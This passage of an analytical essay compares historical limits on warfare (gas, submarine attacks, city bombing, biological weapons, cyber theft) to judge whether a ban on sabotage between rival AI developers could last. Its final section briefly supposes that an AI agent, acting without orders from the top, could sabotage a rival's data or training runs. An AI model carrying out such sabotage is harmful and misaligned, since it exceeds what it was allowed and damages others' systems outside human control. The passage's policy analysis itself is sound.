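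The norm also doesn't clearly cover preparation for an attack. In February 2024 the United States and several allies said that hackers working for the Chinese state had broken into American energy, water, transport and communications networks, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. These governments believed the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt the networks in a crisis. China denied the accusation. The hackers are not publicly known to have damaged anything, so they may not have broken the norm.

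A ban on sabotage that allowed espionage would have the same gap. If B found an intruder, it would have to either tolerate someone who might be preparing an attack or treat permitted espionage as a breach.

### Promises that cost little

A state might keep an agreement only because it never wanted to do what the agreement forbids. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that many treaties require little more of states than they would have done anyway. The paper was a reply to scholars who had noticed that states keep most of their treaties and concluded that enforcement matters little. It also argues that "deeper" agreements, which require larger changes in behaviour, need stronger enforcement because states gain more by breaking them.

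Suppose there are 100 developers. Sixty have no interest in sabotage, but 5 per cent of these will commit it anyway, perhaps under a reckless manager. The other 40 are tempted, and half of them will commit it. Fifty-four of the first group and six of the second sign a ban, but it changes nobody's behaviour. About 10 per cent of the signatories will then commit sabotage, compared with about 43 per cent of the others, so the ban will look very effective even though it has prevented nothing.

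The evidence on chemical weapons has a related weakness. Where Morrow found no report that a side had used them, he recorded full compliance. He did this even if the side had no such weapons, because he assumed it could have made some. That assumption is reasonable for an industrial power in a long war, but less so for a poor country in a short one. Some of the recorded compliance therefore comes from states that could not have used chemical weapons anyway.

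Political scientists have tried to separate these effects. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that committed to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments mostly kept that commitment. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that much of this apparent effect came from which governments had chosen to sign. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with similar governments that hadn't signed, and still found the commitment made a difference. But such comparisons can match governments only on what researchers can measure, which doesn't include a secret intention to cheat.

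Morrow's theory incorporates part of the criticism. In Chilton's account of it, the laws of war matter because states reveal their existing preferences by negotiating and ratifying them, which lets their enemies predict how they will fight. Chilton therefore suggests that pressing reluctant states to ratify would be a mistake, since other states would learn less from their ratification. He also notes that almost every state has now joined the Geneva Conventions, so membership no longer reveals much about any particular state.

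Reciprocity is some evidence that preferences alone don't explain why states kept limits. A state with no wish to mistreat prisoners should keep treating them well even if its enemy doesn't, but Morrow found very few cases of such one-sided restraint. Many states therefore wanted an advantage that they gave up only while the enemy did the same.

A signature also doesn't prove that a state intends to comply. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but still ran a biological weapons programme, because it wanted the weapons and had little chance of being caught. If rival developers can't check each other's promises, one that plans to break a promise may be as willing to sign as one that plans to keep it.

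### Comparing the limits

The table compares six limits on the features most likely to explain why some lasted longer. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Limit | Specific wording | Chance of detection | Ability to retaliate in kind | Advantage forgone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | High | High | Low for Britain, because Germany relied less on sea trade | Large for Germany | Failed within a year |
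| Bombing of civilians | Low | High | High on both sides | Large, in the view of many air officers | Failed within a year |
| Gas between Britain and Germany | High | High | High on both sides | Small or uncertain | Held throughout the war |
| Commercial cyber theft | Medium, because it depends on purpose | Medium, often after a delay | Low for the United States | Large for China | Intrusions fell, starting before the pledge; accusations later resumed |
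| Biological weapons | Medium, because it depends on purpose | Low | None for the United States after it destroyed its stocks | Large, in the Soviet view | The Soviet Union broke it secretly for nearly twenty years |
| Peacetime attacks on infrastructure | Low | High for blackouts, low for hidden access | Varies; low for Ukraine | Large in a crisis | Weak, with several alleged breaches |

Specific wording was not enough, since states broke the submarine rules even though they were as clear as the ban on gas. Detection was not enough either, since states bombed cities even though they could not hide it. But detection seems necessary when a state badly wants what it has promised to give up. Regular inspections would have made it much harder for the Soviet Union to run a secret weapons programme.

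There is better evidence that the size of the advantage and the ability to retaliate matter. Valentino and colleagues found that states killed more civilians when they had more to gain by it, and Morrow found that, across many wars, states responded to their enemies' conduct. The Incidents at Sea Agreement and the satellite clause of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also fit. Either side could have answered a breach in kind, and neither had much to gain from collisions or from losing its view of the other's missiles. But the ban on gas had all these features, and armies also disliked the weapon. Six cases can't show which of these mattered most, or whether the ban would have held without one of them.

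### How far the record carries over to AI

A and B should be able to retaliate in kind, because each has data centres, software and training runs that the other could damage. But retaliation would be much slower than in most of the wars Morrow studied. Soldiers know within minutes that the enemy has used gas, while B might take months to learn that A had corrupted its data, and might keep its side of the bargain all that time with nothing in return.

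A government can keep its promise more easily if a breach would need orders, as a gas attack does. An attack by a state's intelligence service would need them too. Sabotage by an engineer or an AI agent is more like the killing of civilians, because it could happen without any decision at the top. The sinking of the *Athenia* and the first bombs on central London show how such an act can weaken a limit before either government has worked out what happened. A and B would therefore do better if few people and few AI agents could reach a rival's systems.

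Morrow finds that first violations tend to come early, which suggests that A and B should have their inspections and incident channel working on the day a ban begins. He also finds weak evidence that retaliation stays within one kind of rule, which gives some hope that a ban on sabotage could survive disputes over espionage or distillation. But these precedents all concern states. A company can change owners, lose funding or come under new orders from its government, and nobody has comparable data on promises between rival companies.

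The biggest difference is probably how much each side would give up by keeping a limit. British and German generals doubted that gas would win the war for them, whereas a developer might think that one well-timed act of sabotage would decide who controls advanced AI. Germany's restraint in 1945 shows that a state can keep a limit even when it has almost nothing left to lose, which we would not expect from the sceptics' argument. But Germany still had reason to fear a response and little reason to think gas would save it. If one side believed that it could secretly cripple the other's AI project and then be safe from retaliation, it would have neither reason to hold back.
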